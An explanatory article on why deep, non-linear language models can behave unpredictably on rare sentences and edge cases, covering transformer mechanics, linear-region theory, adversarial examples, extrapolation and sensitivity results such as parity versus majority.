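# Depth, non-linearity and the unpredictable behaviour of language models on rare sentences and edge cases

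## How deep language models work and what counts as a rare input

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. For example, after "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). A program can generate text by choosing a word from these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are neural networks made of many layers of arithmetic. Training on very large amounts of text sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called weights.

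A deep model has many layers, and a non-linear one includes steps that do more than add up weighted inputs. People often cite these two properties to explain why a model that handles ordinary sentences well fails on an unusual one. Older language software used human-readable features, such as word classes and grammatical relations. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, noted that the neural models replacing it had a reputation for being more opaque. A model may also fail on an unusual sentence because its training data contained few similar examples.

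### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the standard design for large language models. In *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, Linzen (2019) quotes a test item that opens "The farmer that the parents love". The next word can be "swims" but not "swim", because the subject is "farmer", although "parents" is closer to the verb. The steps below follow an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

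The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are one token each. Other languages need more tokens per word. For example, a German title of 12 words becomes 27 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. In the original 2017 transformer, this list had 512 numbers. In the simplest design, the model adds a second vector for the token's position, so that "farmer" as the second token is represented differently from "farmer" as the tenth.

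Attention then moves information between positions. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. For position i and any position j up to and including i, it computes

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output at position i is the sum of the value vectors under those weights. If the query at "love" matches the key at "farmer", information that the subject is singular reaches the place where the model has to predict the verb. Several such attention heads, eight in the original design, run side by side, and a further matrix combines their outputs.

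Next comes the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately:

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

Here W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ are constants. The first matrix expands the 512 numbers to 2,048 units, and the second brings them back to 512. Between these two steps, the model applies a non-linear activation function to each unit. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit therefore contributes nothing unless its weighted sum is above zero.

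Two further parts hold the block together. The residual connection adds the output of attention, and later that of the feed-forward block, to the vector that went in, so the earlier content stays in the sum. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. This keeps the numbers in a range that suits training. In full, a block turns its input x into an output h in two lines:

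o = x + Attention(LayerNorm(x))

h = o + FFN(LayerNorm(o))

After the last block, the model compares the final vector at "love" with the embedding of every vocabulary entry, which gives each entry a score called a logit. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model gets the sentence right if "swims" has a higher probability than "swim".

Current models keep this outline. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds them structurally similar to GPT-2, from 2019, although a gated activation function, SwiGLU, has replaced the smooth curve GELU. Many also use a mixture of experts, which Raschka explains as replacing one feed-forward block with several. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from November 2026, selects 16 of 896 such blocks for each token and adds two that always run. It has 93 layers. GLM-5.4, from the same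 month, has 78 distinct layers but runs 28 of them twice, so each token passes through 106. Depth here means the number of layers a network applies one after another, so GLM-5.4 is the deeper of the two.

Once training has fixed the weights, a model computes the same probabilities for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the output procedure as completely deterministic. Randomness enters when a program samples the next word from these probabilities, but a model can be hard to predict even without sampling.

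### Why language needs a non-linear step

A language model can rate the sentiment of a sentence: as Jurafsky and Martin show, one asks for the sentiment and checks whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. Suppose that a much simpler program tried to do the job by adding up fixed weights, with g for "good", d for "bad", m for "not" and a constant c. A total above zero means positive. Four phrases give four requirements:

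- "good" is positive: c + g > 0
- "not bad" is positive: c + d + m > 0
- "bad" is negative: −c − d > 0
- "not good" is negative: −c − g − m > 0

When the four lines are added together, everything on the left-hand sides cancels, which leaves 0 > 0. So no choice of weights can work, however much data the program has.

Two ReLU units are enough to solve the problem. Let x be +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and let n be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. The score is

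x − 2 ReLU(x + n − 1) + 2 ReLU(−x + n − 1).

| Phrase | x | n | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| not good | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| bad | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| not bad | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

This pattern is called XOR, because the phrase is negative if it contains either "bad" or "not" but not both. A perceptron, which is a single neural unit with a threshold, cannot represent XOR (UNC Charlotte, *neural networks* slides). The question of which such functions a simple neural unit can compute goes back to Minsky and Papert's work of 1969 (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025).

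In the additive program, "not" had one weight, which a person could look up. With the solution, "not" lowers the score of "good" by 2 and raises that of "bad" by 2, so a person has to know the rest of the phrase to state its effect. A large network contains many such switches. They divide its possible inputs into linear regions, and within each region the network behaves as one linear formula.

Adding layers lets a model compute more only if there are non-linear steps between them. Applying two weight matrices in succession is equivalent to applying a single matrix, so a stack of purely linear layers could do no more than one linear layer. In a transformer, the activation function is non-linear, and so are the softmax in attention and the division in layer normalisation, which also make the effect of one number depend on others.

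Training adjusts the weights that feed a ReLU unit only on examples that switch the unit on, because small changes to those weights don't affect the output while the unit is off. If a unit responds only to an unusual pattern, few training examples correct its weights.

### The long tail of words and constructions

Unusual patterns are, taken together, very common. Zipf's law states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. This produces a long tail of rare words. In the LOB corpus of about one million words, about 42,000 of the roughly 50,000 different words occur fewer than ten times, according to *Using Single Layer Networks for Discrete, Sequential Data*.

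Grammar also has a few common patterns and many rare ones. In linguistics, a construction is a pattern that pairs a form with a function, such as the double object in "give someone something". Van Eecke and Beuls (2026), in *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora*, extracted 40,688 constructions from 154,391 English utterances. The constructions' frequencies followed Zipf's law, and 48.4% of them occurred only once. The law also held for patterns that were not tied to particular words. Within a single construction, some verbs are common and others rare. The double object appeared 650 times with "give" and once with "win". The share of patterns that occur only once depends on how finely the method divides them, and errors by the automatic parser may add some that a linguist would not recognise.

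A training set is far larger than this corpus. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. If an utterance averages 20 tokens, a pattern that occurs once in 154,391 utterances would appear nearly five million times in that much similar text. A pattern that is rare in a linguist's corpus may therefore be well covered in training, and the patterns with few examples in a large model's training data are much rarer.

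A rare construction is a grammatical pattern that seldom occurs in text. In "a beautiful five days", for example, the singular "a" introduces a plural noun, which English normally forbids, yet speakers accept the phrase. Rarity varies with the kind of text. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) lists patterns that occurred at most once in a sample from the New York Times but more than ten times in similar-sized samples of machine-written news. They include the one-word sentence "But!" and the phrase type in "We slept the last mile". The low counts in the newspaper sample could be due to chance, since people do use all of these patterns.

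Rare words are a separate matter from rare constructions, and on their own they did little harm to most grammatical choices in the seven open models that White and Arase (2026) tested in *FreqBLiMP*. They took 67 types of minimal pair, a pair of sentences that differ in one respect and of which only one is acceptable. They rebuilt each type with common words and again with very rare ones, which occur less than once in six million words. The rare words made the sentences much less probable, but the share of pairs in which the acceptable sentence scored higher fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, from a starting level of 76 to 79%. The losses were largest where the answer depended on a fact about the particular word, such as whether the verb "loll" has a passive. Subject-verb agreement, which word endings mark openly, held up well.

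### Edge cases, distributions and shortcuts

An edge case is an input at or beyond the limits of what training covered. It may contain unusual words, such as a glitch token, which is a vocabulary entry that a model cannot process reliably. It may have an unusual structure, such as four clauses nested one inside another, or an unusual encoding, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. It may also be unusually long. Jurafsky and Martin point out that when a model learns a separate vector for each position, training includes many examples of early positions and few of the last ones, so the vectors for the last ones may be poor.

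Researchers call test data in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. A rare input can be either. Linzen and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on other Wikipedia sentences, so the test data was in-distribution. They counted the distracting nouns between subject and verb, which are nouns whose number differs from the subject's, like "parents" in the farmer sentence. In 95% of cases there were none, and in only 0.25% were there three or more. When there were four distracting nouns, the model chose the wrong verb form more than half the time. For an out-of-distribution test, other researchers replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same class, producing sentences like "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy bark". Accuracy fell, though less than it would have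 if the models had relied only on which words often appear together.

These counts also show how a shortcut arises, that is, a surface cue that gives the right answer on most training data but not in general. "Make the verb agree with the nearest noun before it" is not a rule of English grammar, but it is correct whenever there are no distracting nouns, and so in at least 95% of the Wikipedia cases. Word pairs can also be shortcuts. Early work showed that a neural network could tell "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" from the ungrammatical "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?", which looked like knowledge of syntax. Linzen notes that a program that considers only one preceding word makes the same choice, because "who is" is a more frequent pair than "who crying".

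### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

When people call a model's behaviour unpredictable, they may mean that they can't tell from its benchmark scores which rare inputs it will get wrong. Belinkov and Glass observe that most benchmarks come from ordinary text and so reflect how often each phenomenon naturally occurs. If a model got half of the sentences with three or more distracting nouns wrong and all the others right, its score would drop by only an eighth of a percentage point. A model with a better average score can even do worse on rare sentences. In a 2018 comparison that Linzen describes, an attention-only network predicted the average word better than a recurrent network, an older design that reads word by word, but made three times as many errors on sentences with four distracting nouns. Those networks were small by present standards, but an average can hide rare failures in a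 model of any size.

"Unpredictable" can also mean that a model's behaviour varies between training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and a number called the seed determines them. Two models trained with different seeds may reach the same average score and still give different answers to the same rare sentence.

In a third use, the word means that a tiny change to the input flips the output. An extra space or a synonym can be enough if the two most likely next tokens have almost equal logits. Some flips are correct, since adding "not" before "good" should reverse the answer.

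A failure can have one of these properties without the others. If every copy of a model learned the nearest-noun rule, all of them would fail on the farmer sentence, regardless of the seed or changes to the spacing. The failure would be stable, but an average score would still hide it.

The candidate causes are the architecture (including depth and the activation function), scarce data, shortcuts and chance in training. They are hard to separate because they can act together, as the negation formula shows. Let n now count the occurrences of "not". The scores of the four phrases stay the same, but "not not good" gets −3, strongly negative, where logic would make it positive. Adding the terms

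4 ReLU(x + n − 2) − 4 ReLU(−x + n − 2)

leaves the four scores unchanged and moves "not not good" to +1. A network that had learned only from the four phrases would have no evidence for preferring one formula to the other. The non-linear units make both possible, the missing example leaves the matter open, and the starting weights may decide it. Architecture may tip the balance as well: in an experiment that Linzen reports, researchers withheld the sentences that would have settled how to form a question, and networks that differed only in the details of one equation generalised in surprisingly different ways.

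## What theory says about depth and non-linear activations

One way to measure how complicated a ReLU network can be is to count its linear regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*) define each region as connected and as large as possible, to make the count exact. Each region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*).

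The two ReLU units in the negation formula from the previous section have the boundary lines x + n = 1 and −x + n = 1, which cross and so create four regions. Raising n lowers the score in one region, raises it in another and has no effect in the other two.

Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, use geometry to count the regions of a single layer with two inputs, where each unit draws one line across the plane. A new line crosses each of the m existing lines at most once, so they cut it into at most m + 1 segments, and each segment splits one region in two. So m lines give at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions, which is 211 for twenty units. With one input, each unit adds one break point, so twenty units give at most 21 pieces.

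### The sawtooth example

Adding layers can do much more than adding units to one layer. Take the function

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

for inputs between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second half, so its graph looks like a tent with two straight pieces.

Feeding the output of T into a second copy of T gives a function with four pieces. As x moves from 0 to 1/2, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output traces a complete tent. As x moves from 1/2 to 1, the first copy's output falls back to 0, and the second copy's output traces another tent. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so L copies give a sawtooth with 2^L pieces. Each copy needs one layer of two ReLU units. Ten layers, with 20 units in all, therefore produce 1,024 pieces, while one layer of 20 units can produce at most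 21. A single layer would need 1,023 units to produce the same sawtooth.

The slopes double as well. After ten layers they are +1,024 or −1,024, so two inputs that are almost the same can end up far apart:

| Layers | Pieces | Output for 0.300 | Output for 0.301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.800 | 0.736 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
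| 10 | 1,024 | 0.800 | 0.224 |

This is the best mathematical support for the idea that depth makes behaviour hard to anticipate. Someone who tested the ten-layer network on 100 evenly spaced inputs would miss most of its 512 teeth. On the other hand, the rule behind the sawtooth is simple: double the number, subtract the result from 2 if it is above 1, and do this ten times in total. A person who knows the rule can predict every output, so a large number of pieces does not by itself make a network unpredictable.

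### Depth and the maximum number of regions

Pascanu and colleagues compared deep and shallow ReLU networks with the same number of units, and Montúfar and colleagues strengthened the result a year later. Both papers rely on the mechanism that produces the sawtooth. Montúfar and colleagues compare this mechanism to folding, because a layer can map several separate parts of the input space onto the same values. Whatever the later layers compute on those values appears in all of those parts, much as a cut through a folded sheet appears in several places when the sheet is unfolded.

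Their theorem concerns a network with n₀ inputs and L layers of n units each, where n is at least n₀. For the best choice of weights, the number of linear regions is at least

⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,n₀)].

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. With two inputs and ten layers of four units, each of the first nine layers multiplies the count by 4 and the last multiplies it by 11, giving 4⁹ × 11, or about 2.9 million. A single layer of 40 units reaches at most 821. The maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width.

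The regions of a deep network share the same weights, which limits how they can differ from one another. Pascanu and colleagues consider this an advantage. They argue that if all the regions were independent, deep networks would badly overfit, fitting their training examples but failing on new ones. Shared weights restrict a network to functions that look complicated but have a simple underlying structure. Sharing can also spread an error, because a wrong computation in a late layer appears in every part of the input space that the earlier layers have folded together.

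A theorem about the best choice of weights does not show whether training will find them. Berzal (2026) notes in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* that the approximation theorems, which show that networks can represent almost any function, likewise guarantee nothing about training or performance on new data.

### Averages and trained networks

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that when a network's weights are random, as they are at the start of training, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the length of the segment and the total number of units. By this measure, a network with ten layers of 100 units is about as complicated as a network with one layer of 1,000.

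A ReLU unit adds a break point, and so starts a new linear piece, wherever its weighted sum crosses zero. In the sawtooth network, the signal reaching the tenth layer rises and falls so steeply that it crosses a unit's threshold 512 times. Standard random weights keep the slopes moderate from layer to layer, so the signal crosses each threshold only a few times and each unit adds a roughly constant number of pieces. The guarantee weakens for deep networks with very narrow layers, because the constant in the theorem grows with the sum of 1/width over all layers.

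Hanin and Rolnick also added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the weights of a sawtooth network, and most of the pieces disappeared. This is consistent with the earlier observation by Montúfar and colleagues that a small enough change to the weights never removes a region. When the pieces are less than a thousandth of a unit wide, only very small changes preserve them all, and training is unlikely to arrive at such weights by accident.

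*On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2023) extends the result from ReLU to any activation function made of straight pieces. Under reasonable assumptions about the random weights, the expected number of regions along a path is at most proportional to the product of the depth, the width and the number of pieces in the activation function, so depth affects this bound in the same way as the other two factors.

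To test whether training changes the number of regions, Hanin and Rolnick trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions along lines through the input space. The count fell slightly at first and then recovered, staying close to the number of units throughout.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, found an even larger gap between what a network can represent and what training produces. They trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce functions of one input with a known number of straight pieces. Their theorem requires at least two units for a function with four pieces, but the smallest network that fitted it to within 0.02 had 108. For 16 pieces, the theorem requires at least five units, and the smallest successful network had 144. No network succeeded with 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 units.

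In another experiment, they trained a network with three layers of 32 units on random points in a square, each with a random label, and counted every region in the square. The network began with about 1,150 regions. After 10,000 passes through 500 points it had about 3,900, but after the same number of passes through 10,000 points it had only 68 and had failed to separate the classes. The experiment shows that one architecture can end up with very different numbers of regions depending on the data, although random labels are an extreme case and these networks are tiny.

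The maximum complexity is what some choice of weights could reach, and the average over random weights is what is typical before training. To find out how complicated a particular model is, researchers have to measure it after training. The theorems show that a 100-layer network need not be highly irregular just because its maximum is enormous, but training could still make some networks irregular in some places.

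A count of regions also doesn't measure whether the formula in each region is right, which matters most for rare inputs. As with the weights of a single ReLU unit, this depends largely on how many training examples fall in the region.

### Are networks too non-linear or too linear?

Researchers have argued about a similar question in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify almost any image. They called these altered images adversarial examples. Random noise did far less harm. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise that made the images hardly readable, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced it to zero.

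In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples even for classifiers with no hidden layers. Fooling one of these on every training image took an average change of 0.062 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers. The researchers also called a network's output a highly non-linear function of its input, and described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Others took up the idea that extreme non-linearity was to blame, despite the results for classifiers with no hidden layers.

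Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for the opposite cause: the networks were too linear. Suppose that a model computes a weighted sum w · x and an attacker may change each input number by at most ε. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the sum changes by

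ε × m × n.

If a weighted sum has 10,000 inputs and the weights have an average size of 0.1, changing each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by 10. If the signs of the changes are random and the weights are of similar size, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.1. This explains why adversarial changes have more effect than random noise, without assuming that adversarial inputs lie in pockets of the input space.

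To apply the argument to deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the error, and changed every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. If the networks were extremely non-linear, the gradient at one point would be a poor guide to what happens further away. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, a classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of digits and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. They noted that deep networks can at least represent functions that resist such attacks, which linear models can't. After training on adversarial examples, the same kind of deep network had an error rate of 17.9% on such examples.

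Later work found problems with both accounts. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) determined exactly which linear regions lie on the straight line between an image and its adversarial version. The line crossed many regions, and more than a line in a random direction did, whereas both images would lie in the same region if the network were strictly linear around the original. Networks trained to resist attacks behaved more linearly. These results refute the exact form of the linear explanation, but an approximate form may still hold, because neighbouring regions can have similar slopes and the gradient method does work.

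There is also evidence against the non-linear explanation. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) cites experiments by Tabacof and Valle in which shallow classifiers were easier to fool than deep ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data. They altered images slightly towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class and trained a new network on them. This network still classified many ordinary images correctly. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that do predict the class in real images, much like shortcuts.

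A linear model with many inputs is also fragile in this way, so the fragility does not require depth. When a tiny alteration changes a network's answer, the network may be applying a simple rule that adds up many small effects.

### Far from the training data

Adversarial examples lie very close to familiar inputs, but other theorems concern inputs far from familiar ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied what happens when one multiplies an input by ever larger numbers. A ReLU network has a finite number of regions, so beyond some distance the input stays in the same region. From then on, each class's score changes linearly with distance, and the class whose score has the greatest slope pulls ahead of the others.

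Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores is half the distance. At a distance of 2 the gap is 1, which softmax converts to a confidence of 73%. The confidence is 99.3% at a distance of 10 and above 99.99% at 20. Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in any region. The network becomes more confident as the input becomes stranger, but it is not erratic, because its answer stays the same as the distance grows.

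In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved that a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent to predict a number, approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin. The error in the slope shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/distance. If such a network has learned x² for inputs between −1 and 1 and continues from there with a slope of 2, it will give 5 instead of 9 at x = 3. If the true relationship is linear and the training data covers every direction, the network extrapolates correctly. Its success depends on how well the shape built into the architecture matches the task.

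In both cases the network is often wrong, but a person who knows its architecture can predict how. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets, with inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The outputs often moved towards one constant value, close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. For example, if 70% of the training labels were positive, this guess would be a 70% probability of "positive". They propose that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so the constants added in each layer, which do not depend on the input, determine more of the output.

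The findings of growing confidence and of a return to a cautious guess are compatible because they concern different kinds of input. Hein and colleagues let the numbers in the input grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues used inputs such as blurred photographs and drawings, whose pixel values stay in the normal range. An input can therefore be far from the training data because its values are extremely large or because its pattern is unfamiliar. An unusual sentence is much more like the second case.

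### Which results apply to transformers

Most of these theorems concern networks that consist only of ReLU layers. The softmax in attention produces smooth curves, so a transformer has no linear regions in the strict sense. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, replaced it with hard attention, in which each head copies information only from the token with the highest score. They also left out layer normalisation, kept the keys of the surrounding text fixed and varied the vector of a single token. Under these conditions the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to

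N^(H × L),

where N is the number of tokens, H the number of heads per layer and L the number of layers. This holds as long as there are fewer heads than numbers in a token's vector. With eight heads and six layers, as in the original transformer, doubling the length of the text multiplies the maximum by 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) also concludes that the maximum number of regions a transformer can have grows exponentially with depth. This is a counterpart to Pascanu and Montúfar's basic result, and like that result it gives only a maximum and does not describe trained models. Hanin and Rolnick's average does not apply directly to transformers, because their proof requires an activation function made of straight pieces.

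Su and Liu worked out how far real attention departs from the hard version. The token with the highest score is the same in both. If its score is ahead of all the others by a margin δ, measured after the usual division by √d, the difference between the two outputs is at most

D × (N − 1) × e^(−δ),

where D is the largest distance between the winning token's value vector and any other. For 100 tokens and a margin of 10, this is less than half a percent of D. For a margin of 3 it is almost five times D, which guarantees nothing. The picture of separate regions fits a head that concentrates on one token, but not a head that spreads its attention over many.

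Layer normalisation affects how the theorems about distant inputs apply. Doubling every number in a vector also doubles the mean and standard deviation, so the normalised vector stays practically the same. Current models usually normalise the final vector too, before they compute the logits. This limits how large a logit can become, so the confidence can't keep growing as it does in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. But the limit still allows overconfidence. A normalised vector of 512 numbers has a length of about 22.6 before the learned scaling. If the vocabulary embeddings have length 1, a logit can reach 22.6, which is enough for a probability close to 100%.

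Current models also use activation functions other than ReLU. GELU approaches ReLU for large positive and negative inputs, so linear regions remain a fair approximation away from the bend near zero. SwiGLU multiplies two values that both depend on the input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. The straight-line extrapolation that Xu and colleagues proved for ReLU networks then no longer holds.

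The most important difference is that text consists of separate tokens. A user can replace, add or delete words, but can't multiply a word by 20 or change it by a thousandth. Many regions of a transformer's input space contain no vector that any text could produce, so counting them overstates how varied the model's behaviour is. The linear explanation of adversarial examples relies on many tiny changes at once, whereas editing a text makes a few large ones. A rare construction also doesn't lie far out in any direction of the input space. In "a beautiful five days", every token is common and has a well-trained embedding, and only the combination is unusual.

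The findings of Kang and colleagues are the most relevant to language models on rare sentences, since they cover transformers and unfamiliar patterns of ordinary size. A language model's best guess without seeing the input would be the overall frequency of each word, with words like "the" at the top. A model that fell back on this guess would fail predictably on rare sentences. A model could instead mistake a rare sentence for a common one that differs by a single word. Sensitivity, the number of single-symbol changes to the input that would change the output, is therefore a more useful measure for text than the number of regions.

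## Theory of sentences in which one word flips the answer

A function's sensitivity can differ from one string of symbols to another. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of a given length. Researchers usually study strings of zeros and ones, because each symbol then has only one alternative.

### Parity, majority and stacked negation

Parity tells whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. Majority tells whether there are more ones than zeros. With five symbols there are 32 possible strings:

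| Number of ones | Strings | Sensitivity of parity | Sensitivity of majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Changing any symbol turns an odd count of ones into an even one or the reverse, so parity has a sensitivity of 5 on every five-symbol string. A single change can reverse majority only when the string has two or three ones, as 20 of the 32 strings do. Each of these has a sensitivity of 3, because the result reverses only if the change is to one of the three symbols in the majority. Majority's average sensitivity is therefore 20 × 3 / 32 = 1.875. The gap widens with length, and for 101 symbols parity averages 101 and majority about 8.

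Stacked negation behaves like parity. In the sentence "It is false that it is true that it is false that it is true that the film is good", each of the four truth words can be "true" or "false", and the last word can be "good" or "bad". The verdict is positive if "false" and "bad" together occur an even number of times, so changing any one of these five words reverses it. The XOR example, "not good" and "not bad", is parity on two symbols. A review that lists five separate opinions is more like majority, since changing one adjective changes the verdict only if the opinions are almost evenly split.

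### What a transformer can compute

The sawtooth network from the previous section can compute parity. If attention averages 16 symbols, the result is the number of ones divided by 16. Four copies of the tent function T, applied in sequence, turn this average into 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. The network is small, but an error of 1/32 in the average puts its output halfway between the two answers. For 1,024 symbols, ten copies are enough, but an error of 1/2,048 then has the same effect.

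Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a transformer needs more than one layer to compute parity at every length. In a single layer, each attention head outputs ratios of weighted sums of the input symbols. The paper shows that a function built from a fixed number of such sums has an average sensitivity of at most about √n on n symbols, apart from logarithmic factors, while parity has an average sensitivity of n. Majority stays within this limit, and one layer can compute it. Two layers are enough for parity, but the known two-layer designs have impractical features, such as position vectors that depend on the length of the text. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that avoids these features and can read from left to right, as language models do.

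A single layer can compute parity on short strings if it has enough heads. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), k heads are enough for k symbols but not for k + 1.

### Why transformers favour low sensitivity

Training may rarely find a function even when a transformer can compute it. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured the average sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) with random weights, mostly on strings of 20 symbols. A function chosen at random would have an average sensitivity of about 10. The transformers were far below this, and also below the LSTMs. With the starting weights that developers use in practice, both types had low sensitivity, and the transformers again had less.

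Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 symbols with random labels until they fitted every example. Both became more sensitive during training, but the transformers remained less sensitive than the LSTMs. The transformers also failed to learn parity on 40 symbols from 30,000 examples, while the LSTMs learned it easily. When only four of the 40 symbols affected the correct label, the transformers generalised well, even with 5 to 20% of the training labels wrong, but the LSTMs stayed close to chance on new strings.

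In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) traced the bias to the averaging in attention. If a head spreads its attention over n symbols, changing one of them moves the average by only about 1/n. To flip the answer, the network has to amplify this difference with large weights or layer normalisation, which divides by a vector's standard deviation.

For example, suppose one symbol decides whether a vector is (0.01, −0.01) or (−0.01, 0.01). The standard deviation is 0.01, so normalisation turns these vectors into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the small difference becomes a large one. Now suppose a slight change in the weights adds 0.05 to the first number. The vectors become (0.06, −0.01) and (0.04, 0.01), and normalisation turns both into (1, −1), so the symbol no longer has any effect.

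A transformer that computes parity on long strings therefore needs almost exactly the right weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that even a tiny random change to the weights causes a large error once the input is long enough, provided that the vectors are wide compared with the number of layers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, which can easily miss such a precise solution. In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 symbols, the solutions for parity became steadily more sensitive to small changes in the weights as the strings grew longer. The solutions for majority were far less sensitive, and length made little difference to them.

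The bias toward low sensitivity is stronger when training data is scarce. Hahn and Rofin created random functions on strings of ten symbols, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and then used the trained models to label all 1,024. The functions the models learned were less sensitive than the true ones, and models trained on fewer strings learned less sensitive functions.

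In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the space of possible weights each function occupies. Layer normalisation divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ is the standard deviation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers considered two cases.

If ε is greater than zero, one layer can amplify a difference by a factor of at most 1/√ε. For fixed weights, the effect of one symbol on the output then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the score must also clear a fixed margin, the transformer can compute only a function that always gives the same answer on sufficiently long strings. This limit is very loose in practice, and each further layer loosens it. With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, the factor is about 316 per layer, so six layers could amplify a difference by about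 10¹⁵.

If ε is zero, amplification has no upper limit, but large amplification requires nearly equal numbers in a vector, and few settings of the weights produce them. Kövér and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly has at least

n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero once n is large enough, where D is the length of its vectors and L the number of layers. A function chosen at random has even one such string only about 63% of the time, so the result reflects a bias of transformers. Parity has no such strings, while majority has a great many. Kövér and colleagues conclude that functions without zero-sensitivity strings are unlearnable for long inputs. The proof itself covers random weights. To extend it to trained models, they rely on other research that links the share of weight space a function occupies to how well training generalises towards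 it.

### The error that the theory predicts

A bias towards low sensitivity should make a model keep its answer when a decisive word changes. An erratic model would instead change its answer after unimportant edits. The theory therefore predicts a systematic error that a person could anticipate and that should recur across training runs.

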